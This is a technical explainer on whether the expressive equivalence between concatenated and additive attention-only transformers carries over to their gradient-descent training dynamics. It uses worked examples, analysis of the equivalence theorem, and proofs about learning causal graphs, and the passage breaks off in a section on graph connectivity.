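# Does equal expressivity imply equal training dynamics in concatenated and additive transformers?

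## What are concatenated and additive transformers, and what would it mean for them to train alike?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models. It processes a sequence by keeping one vector of numbers for each item and revising those vectors layer by layer. In an additive transformer, the standard design, each layer adds its output to the existing vector, so the vector's length stays the same. In a concatenated transformer, each layer appends its output as new coordinates, so the vector gets longer with depth. Most papers call the concatenated design a "disentangled transformer".

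Many mathematical proofs about training concern the concatenated design because it is easier to analyse. The usual justification for this choice is a theorem that the two designs, reduced to their attention layers, can compute the same functions. A model's function class, or expressivity, is the set of input-output functions it can compute for some choice of weights. Its parameterization is how the trainable weights encode a function. Training changes the function only by adjusting the weights, so two models with the same function class but different parameterizations may still learn differently.

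### Tokens, attention and the residual stream

A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has S tokens and the sequence has T positions. The simplest way to represent a token numerically is a one-hot vector, which has S entries, all zero except for a 1 at the token's index. A standard transformer multiplies this vector by an embedding matrix E to get a vector of width d, does the same for the position with a second matrix P, and adds the two results. Token s at position i therefore starts as Ee_s + Pe_i, where e_s and e_i are the one-hot vectors for the token and the position.

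The vector the model keeps for each token from then on is called the residual stream. Its width d ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel, because the layers exchange information only through it. A layer "reads" by applying a matrix to the stream and "writes" by adding a vector to it. The textbook account in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still defines the modern transformer by this additive rule.

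Attention heads move information between tokens. A head multiplies each token's vector by three trained matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The score for a pair of tokens i and j is the inner product of i's query and j's key, and a mask removes every pair in which j comes after i. The softmax function then exponentiates the remaining scores for token i and divides each by their total, so the resulting weights are positive and sum to one. For example, scores of 3, 0 and 0 become weights of about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. The head's output for token i is the weighted average of the values.

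Now stack the token vectors as the rows of a matrix h. The scores are the entries of hQKᵀhᵀ, so they depend on the query matrix Q and the key matrix K only through the product A = QKᵀ. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, accordingly define

attn(h; A) = softmax(mask(hAhᵀ)) h

and write the output of a head with value matrix V as attn(h; QKᵀ)Vᵀ. A model with merged attention trains A itself; a model with factored attention trains Q and K. Practitioners use the factored form because merged matrices cost too much computation, as Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*.

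After the last layer, an output matrix W_O converts the stream into a score for each possible next token. Full transformers also have multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are small networks that act on each token's vector separately, and layer normalization, which rescales the vectors before each layer. Elhage and colleagues leave out both. They call omitting the MLPs a dramatic simplification and consider omitting normalization more superficial.

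### Adding and appending

With m heads, one layer of the additive transformer performs

h ← h + attn(h; Q₁K₁ᵀ)V₁ᵀ + … + attn(h; QₘKₘᵀ)Vₘᵀ

and one layer of the concatenated transformer performs

h ← [h, attn(h; A₁), …, attn(h; Aₘ)]

where the brackets set matrices side by side.

If a token's stream is (1, 0) and a head outputs (0.5, 0.5), adding them gives (1.5, 0.5). A stream of (0.5, 0.5) and an output of (1, 0) give the same sum, so every later layer must treat the two cases alike. Concatenating them instead gives different vectors, (1, 0, 0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0).

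An additive transformer can avoid such collisions if its heads write to different subspaces (separate sets of directions in the stream). But the stream has limited room. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions.

Appending means that the heads' outputs don't have to share space, but it makes the stream wider. In the definition by Nichani and colleagues, the stream starts with S + T coordinates, and a layer with m heads multiplies the width by 1 + m because every head copies the entire stream. In one of their experiments, with 10 tokens, 20 positions and two layers of one head each, the width goes from 30 to 60 to 120. Twelve such layers would need 122,880 coordinates.

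### From readable programs to training theory

The appended stream comes from interpretability research. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) wanted transformers that a person could convert into Python code after training. Earlier work had turned programs into transformers. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to transformer components, and Tracr compiles RASP programs into transformer weights. To extract a program from a trained model, Friedman and colleagues needed each part of the stream to hold one named variable, such as the token or its position, so they concatenated each head's output to its input. They observed that this is the same as padding both with zeros and adding them. A concatenated transformer is in that sense an additive one with a very wide stream, in which each variable has its own reserved coordinates.

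Their model had other restrictions that theorists later dropped. In each head, one-hot gates select one variable for the query, one for the key and one for the value. Each token attends to exactly one token, and the MLPs are lookup tables. Each head copies only one variable, with k possible values, so the width is (2 + L × H) × k for L layers of H heads and grows linearly with depth. Because gradient methods need smooth functions, Friedman and colleagues trained with a continuous approximation of the discrete choices and gradually sharpened it. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) still uses this original version and describes heads that begin with mixtures of candidate variables and end with sharp selections.

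Nichani and colleagues kept the appended stream but went back to ordinary softmax attention. The benefit is clearest in the first layer, where each token's stream is [e_s, e_i], a token part next to a position part. The matrix A therefore has four blocks, each with one meaning: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. For example, entry (i, j) of the position-position block is the score for attention from position i to position j, regardless of which tokens are there.

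In the additive transformer, the score between token s at position i and token s′ at position j is (Ee_s + Pe_i)ᵀA(Ee_s′ + Pe_j). This expands into four terms, which contain the tables EᵀAE, EᵀAP, PᵀAE and PᵀAP. These tables hold the same four kinds of information as in the concatenated transformer, but there the tables are the weights themselves, while here one matrix A produces all four. Muşat and colleagues computed such tables from a trained additive transformer and found a clear pattern in them, so the additive weights can still be interpreted.

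This makes proofs shorter. When Nichani and colleagues trained concatenated transformers, almost all blocks stayed small and only three grew, so they could define a reduced model that fixes most blocks at zero and trains only the rest. For 10 tokens and 20 positions, the reduced model trains 400 of the 900 entries in the first attention matrix and 100 of the 3,600 in the second.

Other papers use the concatenated model for similar reasons, but differ in how closely they claim it matches the standard one. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) uses it because it is easy to interpret and analyze, and claims only that the two have the same representational power. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses it because the paths between layers can be traced, and calls it a reasonable proxy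 for the standard model. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues from the equivalence that using the concatenated model "entails no loss of generality", then proves theorems about training it with gradient descent. But equal representational power does not by itself show that results about training one model apply to the other.

### What else changes along with the stream

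The usual concatenated transformer differs from a standard one in several ways. *Selective Induction Heads* (D'Angelo, Croce and Flammarion, 2025) defines the two side by side and gives the fullest list of the differences. The comparison below adds layer normalization, which most of this literature leaves out of both models.

| Component | Standard additive transformer | Usual concatenated transformer |
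|---|---|---|
| Head outputs | Each layer adds them to a stream of fixed width | Each layer appends them as new coordinates |
| Inputs | Trained token and position embeddings, summed | One-hot token and position vectors, side by side |
| Attention scores | Separate matrices Q and K | One matrix A |
| Values | A matrix V in every head | No V; W_O takes over its role |
| MLPs | One after each attention layer | None |
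| Layer normalization | Before each layer | None |

The value matrix is unnecessary because it acts linearly on the weighted average, so any later matrix that multiplies the average can include it. For a head in an early layer, these later matrices are W_O and the attention matrices of the following layers. The last two rows of the table distinguish the concatenated model from transformers used in practice, but not from the additive model in the equivalence theorem, which also has no MLPs or normalization.

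Papers also differ in the other design choices they combine with concatenation. Cheng and colleagues define their concatenated model with separate query, key and value matrices, and encode position by rotating the queries and keys. Varre and colleagues keep value matrices in the first layer and separate query and key matrices in the second, and they do not append the second layer's output. Ye and colleagues replace softmax with a simpler function that sets negative scores to zero, and they fix the output matrix. Muşat and colleagues feed in random Gaussian vectors instead of the one-hot vectors others use. D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, append learned vectors for relative position alongside the copied stream.

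Each of these choices could affect training by itself. If a concatenated and an additive transformer learn differently, the cause may be the merged attention matrix, the missing value matrices or the fixed one-hot inputs rather than the appended stream.

### Four senses of "the same training dynamics"

Training starts from some initial weights, often small random numbers. A loss function measures how far the model's predictions are from the correct ones, and gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight matrix W a small way in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

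W ← W − λ ∂L/∂W

Here L is the loss and λ is the learning rate, which sets the step size. For very small steps, the rule becomes a differential equation called gradient flow, dW/dt = −∂L/∂W. The training dynamics are the path that the weights and the function they compute follow under such a rule. The weight matrices of the two transformers have different shapes, so a comparison has to use the functions the transformers compute, or something that follows from those functions.

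In the strictest sense, the two models train alike if they compute the same function at every step. If they start with weights that make them compute the same function, and train on the same data with the same learning rate, their outputs must agree on every possible input after every update. A single input on which they differ after the first update refutes the claim for that starting point. A slightly weaker version lets the learning rates differ, so that both models follow the same path at different speeds.

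Two models might also go through the same stages in the same order but differ in the details and in how long each stage takes. Varre and colleagues, for example, train a transformer on sequences in which each token depends on the three before it. The loss falls in stages, with plateaus that match the losses of simple predictors that use none, one, two or all three of the preceding tokens. Muşat and colleagues prove that three parameters of a concatenated transformer always emerge in the same order. Even without matching the two models step by step, one can ask whether an additive transformer acquires the corresponding abilities in that order.

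A third possibility is that the two models train differently but reach the same final solution. Equal accuracy on the training distribution is weak evidence for this. Ye and colleagues trained two-layer standard transformers to decide which nodes of a random 20-node graph are connected. Accuracy was almost perfect on new random graphs of the same kind, but fell to nearly zero on graphs made of two separate ten-node chains. The models had learned a shortcut based on how many neighbours each node has, although an exact algorithm was available. Two transformers with equal scores on random graphs could therefore have learned different things, so a fair comparison has to include inputs unlike the training data.

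Finally, the two models might share a guarantee that training succeeds. Nichani and colleagues prove that, for their reduced model, a two-stage form of gradient descent from specified initial weights brings the loss close to its lowest possible value when the sequences are long enough. Additive transformers would share this guarantee if a theorem reached the same conclusion under assumptions they can meet. Such a theorem would not establish whether the two models reach that loss in similar ways. Experiments in which both models succeed cannot provide the guarantee, because they cover only the initial weights and data tested.

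If the two models computed the same function at every step, they would also go through the same training stages and end with the same function, and any guarantee about one model's loss would hold for the other. The reverse does not follow, because two models can pass the same plateaus and then settle on functions that differ on unfamiliar inputs, or reach a near-minimal loss by different routes. A guarantee can also fail to carry over simply because its proof depends on a block of zeros that has no counterpart in the additive weights.

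## What does the equivalence theorem prove, and what does it leave out?

The claim that the two designs can compute the same functions rests on Theorem 3 of Nichani and colleagues, which they prove in an appendix. The theorem has two directions:

- For any additive attention-only transformer, of any width d, there is a concatenated transformer with the same number of layers and heads that gives the same output on every sequence of T tokens.
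- For any concatenated transformer, there is an additive transformer with the same number of layers and heads that gives the same output on every such sequence. The width of this additive transformer equals the final width of the concatenated stream.

In both directions the outputs agree exactly, and the proof gives explicit formulas for the matching weights.

### From additive to concatenated weights

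Multiplying each coordinate of the concatenated stream by the vector it contributes and adding the results gives the additive stream. The proof collects these vectors as the columns of a matrix Z with d rows. Below, a tilde marks anything that belongs to the concatenated transformer.

Before the first layer, the concatenated stream for token s at position i is [e_s, e_i] and the additive stream is Ee_s + Pe_i, so

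Z⁽⁰⁾ = [E, P].

A layer with m heads appends m blocks to the concatenated stream, so Z needs m new blocks of columns:

Z⁽ˡ⁾ = [Z⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾, V₁Z⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾, …, VₘZ⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾].

The weights of the concatenated transformer are then

Ã = (Z⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾)ᵀ QKᵀ Z⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ for each head in layer l, and W̃_O = W_O Z⁽ᴸ⁾,

where L is the number of layers. The published definition of Ã has V where this one has K. That is a misprint, since the rest of the proof and the paper's own one-layer example use K.

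It remains to show that h = h̃Zᵀ after every layer, which the proof does by induction. The equation holds at the start by the choice of Z⁽⁰⁾. Suppose it holds before some layer. The additive head's scores are

hQKᵀhᵀ = h̃ZᵀQKᵀZh̃ᵀ = h̃Ãh̃ᵀ,

which are the concatenated head's scores, so both heads have the same matrix of attention weights. Call it α. The additive head adds αhVᵀ to its stream, and this equals (αh̃)(VZ)ᵀ. The factor αh̃ is the block that the concatenated head appends, and VZ is the matching block of new columns in Z. The equation therefore still holds after the layer. At the end, hW_Oᵀ = h̃(W_O Z⁽ᴸ⁾)ᵀ = h̃W̃_Oᵀ, so the outputs agree.

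With one layer and one head, the formulas reduce to Z = [E, P], Ã = ZᵀQKᵀZ and W̃_O = W_O[Z, VZ]. A case small enough to compute by hand has two tokens, a and b, two positions, and an additive stream of width 2. Token a and position 1 both have the embedding (1, 0), and token b and position 2 both have (0, 1). The matrix QKᵀ is zero except for the entry in row 2, column 1, which is (ln 3)/4, or about 0.275. The matrix V swaps the two coordinates. For the sequence "a b", the two models process the second token as follows.

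| Step | Additive | Concatenated |
|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | (0, 2) | (0, 1, 0, 1) |
| Scores for tokens 1 and 2 | 1.10 and 0 | 1.10 and 0 |
| Attention weights | 3/4 and 1/4 | 3/4 and 1/4 |
| Weighted average | (1.5, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.25, 0.75, 0.25) |
| Stream after the layer | (0.5, 3.5) | (0, 1, 0, 1, 0.75, 0.25, 0.75, 0.25) |

The rows of [Z, VZ] are (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0). Their inner products with the final concatenated stream are 0.5 and 3.5, the two entries of the additive stream. Any output matrix W_O therefore gives the same result in both models.

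In this example, Ã consists of four copies of QKᵀ because the tokens and positions share embeddings. In a concatenated transformer, all 16 entries of Ã could vary independently, but in this additive one only the four entries of QKᵀ can vary unless the embeddings change too.

### From concatenated to additive weights

For the other direction, the additive transformer gets a stream wide enough to hold the final concatenated stream. The embeddings E and P put the one-hot token and position vectors in the first S + T coordinates, and the rest start at zero. In each layer, the query matrix has A in its top-left corner and zeros elsewhere, and the key matrix has an identity matrix in the same corner, so QKᵀ reproduces A. Each head's value matrix copies the occupied coordinates into a block that is still empty, so adding the head's output has the same effect as appending it.

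With one layer and one head, the stream has width 2(S + T). Splitting it into two halves, the weights are

Q = [A, 0; 0, 0], K = [I, 0; 0, 0], V = [0, 0; I, 0], W_O = W̃_O,

where a semicolon starts a new row of blocks and I is the identity matrix. Writing to empty coordinates is a familiar way to build transformers by hand. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) compares an additive transformer built this way to a straight-line program, in which each layer sets new variables, no layer overwrites an old one, and every later layer can read them all.

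### The cost in width

A layer with m_ℓ heads multiplies the width of the concatenated stream by 1 + m_ℓ, so d_ℓ = (1 + m_ℓ)d_{ℓ−1}. With one head per layer, the width doubles at each layer. Twelve layers of 12 heads multiply it by 13¹², or about 2.3 × 10¹³, so a stream that starts with 30 coordinates ends with about 7 × 10¹⁴.

The additive copy must have the final width from the start, so its weight matrices are larger. In the earlier two-layer example, the stream grows from 30 to 120 coordinates. With 10 outputs, that concatenated transformer has 900 + 3,600 + 1,200 = 5,700 weights. A 120-wide additive transformer has 91,200, most of which are zero in the copy.

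The theorem shows that this width is sufficient, but a smaller one also works if we use a shortcut that is not in the paper. No later layer reads the last layer's output, so the last layer's heads can apply their part of W̃_O immediately and write only the result. The two-layer example then needs 60 + 10 = 70 coordinates. Even with this saving, twelve layers of 12 heads would still need about 5 × 10¹³.

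An additive transformer can compute any function that a narrower one can by leaving some coordinates at zero. The set of functions it can compute therefore grows with its width until it equals the concatenated class. So the two designs are equivalent only if the additive one can be as wide as necessary.

At a fixed small width, the additive transformer covers only part of the concatenated class. Suppose the task is to output the one-hot vector of the current token. A concatenated transformer does this by reading the token's coordinates directly. Over the whole vocabulary, the correct outputs are S linearly independent vectors. But an additive transformer computes its output by multiplying a d-dimensional vector by W_O, so its outputs span at most d dimensions. If d is smaller than S, it can't produce all of them exactly. The attention scores have a similar limit, because ZᵀQKᵀZ has rank at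 most d. (What training does when features have to overlap in a narrow stream is a separate question.)

### Many additive weights for each concatenated setting

The conversion from additive to concatenated weights loses information. For example, doubling Q and halving K leaves QKᵀ the same, as does replacing Q by QR and K by K(R⁻¹)ᵀ for any invertible matrix R. One can also change the coordinate system of the entire additive stream, as long as every matrix that reads from or writes to it changes to match. Additive transformers that differ only in these ways have the same concatenated counterpart.

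The size of these families isn't given in the paper, but it follows from the formulas above. In the two-layer, one-head example with an additive stream of width 30, the additive transformer has 6,600 weights. The matrix R provides 900 degrees of freedom in each of the two heads, and the choice of coordinates for the stream provides another 900. None of these 2,700 affects the concatenated weights, so at most 3,900 degrees of freedom remain to determine the 5,700 numbers in Ã and W̃_O. At this width, the conversion therefore produces almost none of the possible concatenated weight settings. Some of the others may still compute the same functions as settings it does produce, because different concatenated weights can also compute the same function. For example, adding a constant to every token-token entry of the first attention matrix and subtracting it from every token-position entry leaves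 all scores unchanged.

The conversion also creates dependencies between numbers that are independent in the concatenated transformer. When Nichani and colleagues trained two-layer concatenated transformers, the important block in the second attention matrix was the one that compares the current token with the token that the first layer copied to an earlier position. This block is a table of S × S separate weights in the concatenated transformer, but in the additive one it is the product EᵀQ₂K₂ᵀV₁E, where the subscripts give the layer. The value matrix V₁ appears in 12 of the 16 blocks of that attention matrix and also in W̃_O, so changing V₁ generally changes many blocks at once. This is one reason a gradient step can have different effects in the two models.

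### What else the theorem leaves out

The theorem proves that matching weights exist. It does not involve a loss function, a learning rate or initial weights, and its proof computes no gradients. If training a concatenated transformer finds some solution, the theorem guarantees that a wide enough additive transformer can represent it, but training the additive transformer might never find it.

The theorem covers only attention layers. A short extension of the proof covers MLPs too, if the concatenated transformer appends the activations of the MLP's hidden units. The MLP's first matrix can absorb Z, and its second matrix supplies the new columns of Z. Layer normalization breaks the induction. It divides each token's vector by a measure of its size, and the size of h̃Zᵀ generally differs from the size of h̃, so one fixed matrix no longer relates the two streams.

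Theorem 3 assumes one trained vector per position, so other position encodings need a similar check. Some papers instead add to each score a trained number that depends only on the distance between the two tokens. The induction still works there, since the number doesn't depend on the stream. Cheng and colleagues use rotations that come between Q and K, so a single matrix A can't replace the two. The argument still works if queries and keys stay separate and each absorbs a copy of Z, but the theorem they cite doesn't cover this case.

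### How papers use the theorem

Nichani and colleagues write that, "given this equivalence", they study the concatenated transformer in the rest of their paper. Later papers cite the theorem for several kinds of results, but it supports some better than others.

The equivalence theorem is most useful for results showing that a transformer can do something. In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) call concatenated transformers "a faithful object of theoretical study" because of the equivalence. They then construct a two-layer concatenated transformer, with k heads in the first layer and one in the second, that predicts the next token by comparing the last k tokens with every earlier stretch of k tokens. Partial matches count, but closer matches get more weight. Positions affect only the attention scores, so the residual stream starts with one coordinate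 per vocabulary item. With a vocabulary of three tokens and k = 2, its width grows from 3 to 9 to 18. The second direction of the theorem, adjusted for these position scores, gives an additive transformer that makes the same predictions. D'Angelo and Flammarion also prove an existence result, by constructing a three-layer transformer that carries out one step of mirror descent, an optimization method suited to probabilities.

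Proving that additive transformers can't do something requires the first direction of the theorem and a concatenated model general enough to include every additive transformer. Ye and colleagues study how well concatenated transformers can decide which nodes of a graph are connected. They prove that L layers are enough for every graph in which the shortest path between any two connected nodes has at most 3ᴸ steps. This result carries over to an additive transformer with the same attention function and a width of 2ᴸ⁺¹n for n nodes, which is 160 for two layers and 20 nodes. They also prove that concatenated transformers with non-negative weights can't handle all graphs with longer paths. This limit doesn't automatically carry over to additive transformers, because Ye and colleagues' model fixes W̃_O as a row of identity matrices, while the conversion requires W̃_O = W_O Z⁽ᴸ⁾, and the converted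 attention matrices can have negative entries. For standard transformers, they support the limit with experiments rather than a proof.

*On the Computational Hardness of Transformers* (2026) uses a related equivalence more carefully. It compares adding the outputs of the heads within one layer with placing them side by side. A transformer of width m that places H heads' outputs side by side can simulate one of width m/H that adds them. Lower bounds on the computation needed for the narrower transformer therefore also apply to the wider one. The argument is sound because it accounts for the change in width and because such bounds depend on what a transformer computes, regardless of how its weights were found.

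Neither direction of the equivalence theorem is enough to establish results about training. Cheng and colleagues' claim to lose no generality is at most true of the functions a concatenated transformer can compute. In the model they analyse, gradient descent trains one block of the query matrix in each layer, while the keys, values and output matrix stay fixed. The theorem applies to the full class of concatenated transformers, and most additive transformers have no counterpart in this restricted model.

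There is still a good case for studying concatenated transformers first, because every training result for them is also a result about one particular additive transformer, with a very wide stream and most of its weights frozen. We get this transformer by taking the additive copy from the second direction of the theorem, freezing its embeddings, keys and values, and training only W_O and the corner of each query matrix that holds A. The key matrix is the identity on that corner, so the gradient there equals the gradient for A in the concatenated transformer. With the same learning rate, gradient descent then produces the same function in both models at every step. This observation is not part of the published theorem.

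An ordinary additive transformer might behave similarly if its stream is wide enough. Muşat and colleagues describe the concatenated stream as equivalent to a very large additive stream in which all activations are almost orthogonal. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal, so such a stream could keep activations separate without reserving coordinates for each. The concatenated model also suggests specific attention patterns to look for in standard transformers, and several of these papers look for them. Whether the training results hold in standard transformers depends on what happens when the stream is narrower and gradient descent also trains the embeddings, keys and values.

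## What has been proved about gradient descent on concatenated transformers?

Nichani and colleagues, whose paper contains the equivalence theorem, prove as their main result that a small concatenated transformer can learn through gradient descent which earlier token each token depends on. Ye and colleagues prove results about when training on graph connectivity favours an exact algorithm over a shortcut. Both proofs cover models with many more restrictions than the general concatenated transformer. Whether the results could hold for additive transformers depends on which steps of the proofs use those restrictions.

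### A prediction task with a hidden graph

In the task of Nichani and colleagues, the same graph connects the T positions of every sequence. Each position has at most one parent, which is always an earlier position. Each sequence has its own transition matrix π, where π(s′|s) is the probability that a token is s′ if its parent is s. Tokens without a parent are drawn from the stationary distribution μ, which gives the long-run frequency of each token under π. The last token is instead drawn uniformly at random, and the model must predict which token would follow it under π.

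A model therefore has to store the graph in its weights and estimate π from each sequence separately. Researchers call this estimation in-context learning because the model adapts to its input without changing its weights.

If each position's parent is the position just before it, the sequence is a Markov chain. The natural solution is then an induction head, an attention circuit that finds earlier occurrences of the current token and predicts the tokens that followed them. In the sequence "c a b c a b a c a", the last token is a, which was followed earlier by b twice and by c once, so the induction head predicts b with probability 2/3 and c with 1/3. These estimates approach the true probabilities as the sequence gets longer.

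### The reduced model

The reduced model keeps only the three blocks that grew when Nichani and colleagues trained complete concatenated transformers. It fixes the one in the output matrix at the identity, which leaves two matrices to train. A⁽¹⁾ is a T × T table of scores between positions, and A⁽²⁾ is an S × S table of scores between tokens. If the rows of X are the one-hot token vectors and x_T is the last of them, the model computes

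f = Xᵀ softmax( softmax(mask(A⁽¹⁾)) X A⁽²⁾ᵀ x_T ).

This has three steps:

1. Each position copies a weighted average of the tokens at itself and earlier positions. The weights come from A⁽¹⁾ and are the same for every sequence.
2. The last token compares itself with these copies, using A⁽²⁾, and attends most to the positions where the match is best.
3. The model outputs the weighted average of the original tokens at those positions.

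An induction head requires the entries of A⁽¹⁾ that link each position to the previous one to be large, and A⁽²⁾ to be a large multiple of the identity. In the example, positions 3, 6 and 8 then hold a copy of the token a. The last token attends to these positions and averages their own tokens, b, b and c.

Because f is an average of one-hot vectors, its entries are already probabilities, and the model needs no final softmax. But a token that is missing from the sequence gets probability zero, which could make the usual loss infinite. The proof avoids this by adding a small constant ε inside the logarithm:

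L = −E[ Σ_{s′} π(s′|s_T) log(f_{s′} + ε) ].

The expectation covers every sequence that the task could produce, so the theorem is about training with unlimited data.

The evidence for the reduction is experimental. On 20 random graphs with 20 positions each, trained concatenated transformers gave the true parent an average of 0.837 of the first-layer attention, with a standard deviation of 0.054 between graphs. No theorem shows that the omitted blocks stay small when gradient descent also trains them.

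### Two stages of training

Training starts with A⁽¹⁾ = 0 and A⁽²⁾ = β₀I, where β₀ is small and positive. At first, each position therefore attends equally to itself and everything before it, and the last token attends very slightly more to copies of itself. The algorithm then trains A⁽¹⁾ with A⁽²⁾ fixed, and then A⁽²⁾ with A⁽¹⁾ fixed.

Write α_ij for the first-layer attention from position i to position j. In the first stage, the second layer attends almost uniformly because β₀ is tiny, so the prediction is close to the token frequencies in the sequence. Keeping only terms of first order in β₀ gives

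−∂L/∂A⁽¹⁾_ij ≈ (β₀/ST) α_ij (g_ij − Σ_k α_ik g_ik),

where

g_ij = E_π[ Σ_{s,s′} (π(s′|s)/μ(s′)) · P(s_j = s, s_i = s′) ] − 1.

An entry of A⁽¹⁾ grows if its g is higher than the attention-weighted average for its row. Entries that already get more attention also change faster. In matrix form, gradient descent multiplies the vector of g values for row i by diag(α_i) − α_iα_iᵀ. This matrix is a preconditioner, meaning it changes the speed and direction of learning.

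It remains to show that the true parent has the highest g. This uses the χ²-mutual information between two random variables,

I(Y; Z) = Σ_{y,z} P(y,z)²/(P(y)P(z)) − 1,

which is zero if they are independent and grows as one reveals more about the other. If j is the parent of i, then P(s_j = s, s_i = s′) = μ(s)π(s′|s), and g_ij becomes exactly the χ²-mutual information between the two tokens, averaged over π.

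For any other earlier position j, the inequality xy ≤ (x² + y²)/2 gives

g_ij ≤ ½ I(s_i; s_parent) + ½ I(s_i; s_j).

In a graph with at most one parent per position, s_j can be related to s_i only through i's parent. The data processing inequality therefore implies that s_j has no more information about s_i than the parent does. The assumptions on π make the inequality strict, so the parent's g is higher than that of any other earlier position.

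However, a position can also attend to itself. The data processing inequality doesn't help in this case, because no other token has more information about a token than the token itself. Substituting j = i into the formula gives g_ii = E_π[Σ_s π(s|s)] − 1, which is zero because the theorem assumes that every entry of π averages 1/S over the possible transition matrices.

A small example with two-token Markov chains, which is not in the paper, shows how much this assumption matters. Each token repeats the previous one with probability 0.9 in half of the sequences and 0.1 in the other half. For position 4, the formula gives the following values.

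| Position attended to | g | Change in score at the first step, in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (itself) | 0 | −0.26 |
| 3 (parent) | 0.64 | +0.38 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.26 |
| 1 | 0.41 | +0.15 |

The score for position 1 rises at first, because its token is also informative. But as attention moves to the parent, the row's average g rises above 0.41 and the score for position 1 starts to fall. If instead every sequence repeated tokens with probability 0.9, g would be 0.8 for position 4 and still 0.64 for its parent, so position 4 would learn to attend to itself. The theorem therefore depends on the variety of the training sequences as well as the architecture.

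Every g is zero for positions without a parent, so their attention stays close to uniform. Nichani and colleagues compare this stage to the Chow–Liu algorithm, which builds a tree by linking the variables with the highest mutual information.

By the end of the first stage, every position that has a parent puts all but a fraction of order 1/T of its attention on that parent, where T is the sequence length. The proof allows on the order of T² log T/(η₁β₀) steps for this, where η₁ is the learning rate. For a Markov chain, β₀ is at most of order T^(−3/2), so doubling the sequence length multiplies the allowed number of steps by more than 11.

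The second stage is simpler because the assumptions treat all tokens alike. The gradient changes all diagonal entries of A⁽²⁾ by one amount and all off-diagonal entries by another, so a single number β, the gap between diagonal and off-diagonal entries, describes the whole matrix. The proof shows that increasing β lowers the loss until β reaches roughly (log T)/12 for a Markov chain. The last token then attends mainly to positions whose parents match it.

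### The guarantee

The theorem bounds how far the final loss can be above L*, the lowest possible loss. It uses an effective sequence length T_eff, which is T divided by the largest number of leaves in any tree of the graph. For a Markov chain, T_eff equals T. The bound is

L(final weights) − L* ≤ C log T / T_eff^(cγ),

where c is a constant, C depends on γ and S, and γ measures how far the transition probabilities stay from zero. The theorem makes these assumptions:

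- Every transition probability is greater than γ/S.
- The next token's distribution depends on the current token by at least a minimum amount, also set by γ.
- Renaming the tokens doesn't change the distribution from which the task draws π.
- Every entry of π averages 1/S.
- At least a fraction γ of the positions have a parent.
- T_eff is at least some polynomial in 1/γ and S.

The proof gives a rate of (log²T/T_eff)^(γ/24), which is very slow. Since γ is at most 1, halving this bound requires sequences at least 2²⁴ (about 17 million) times longer, ignoring the logarithm. In the two-token example, γ is about 0.2 and the factor is about 2¹²⁰. This is only an upper bound, so actual training may do much better. The theorem is mainly useful for showing that gradient descent finds the right mechanism and that the loss approaches its minimum as sequences get longer.

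A second theorem shows that the trained model also predicts well under transition matrices unlike those used in training, as long as their entries are above γ/S. This follows because the model counts transitions in whatever sequence it is given.

### Which steps need the concatenated architecture?

The information-theoretic argument depends least on the architecture. The value g_ij comes from the derivative of the loss with respect to an attention score, so an additive transformer with the same attention patterns and predictions has the same derivative for that score. The data processing inequality still applies because it concerns only the data.

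The next step, from derivatives to changes in the scores, does need separate coordinates. In the reduced model, each score between two positions is a single weight, so gradient descent can raise the parent's score without directly changing any other. In an additive transformer, each score depends on the tokens as well as on position embeddings that may overlap, so the parent's score might not grow fastest even if its derivative is the largest.

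The proof as written depends on the fixed zeros. They make first-layer attention independent of the tokens, which reduces the gradient to the short formula above. Without them, the proof would have to track all the other blocks and bound their effects. The fixed output matrix has a similar role, since it sets which part of the stream determines the prediction before the first layer starts training.

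With merged attention, training can start from A⁽¹⁾ = 0. If the model trained Q and K separately and both started at zero, neither would change, because the gradient of each contains the other as a factor. A proof for factored attention needs a different starting point and has to track both matrices.

The starting value of A⁽²⁾ also matters, because β₀ multiplies the whole first-stage gradient. If β₀ were zero, A⁽¹⁾ would never move, and if it were negative, A⁽¹⁾ would move away from the parent. If we extend the formula to any small A⁽²⁾, which the paper doesn't do, the symmetry between tokens implies that the average diagonal entry of A⁽²⁾ minus its average off-diagonal entry replaces β₀. For random weights centred on zero, this difference is negative about half the time, so freezing a random A⁽²⁾ during the first stage would often fail.

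Training in two stages is probably less important. In the experiments, gradient descent trained all the blocks together from zero and still recovered the graphs. Separating the stages simplifies the proof because only one matrix changes at a time, but the proof therefore doesn't establish what happens when both change at once.

### An algorithm competes with a shortcut

The model that Ye and colleagues analyse takes a graph with n nodes and gives a score to every pair. A positive score means that the two nodes are connected. The input is [I, G], where G is the adjacency matrix. Its entries are 1 for linked nodes and on the diagonal, and 0 elsewhere. Each layer appends

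(1/n) ReLU(hAhᵀ)h,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is the sum of all the n × n blocks in the final stream.

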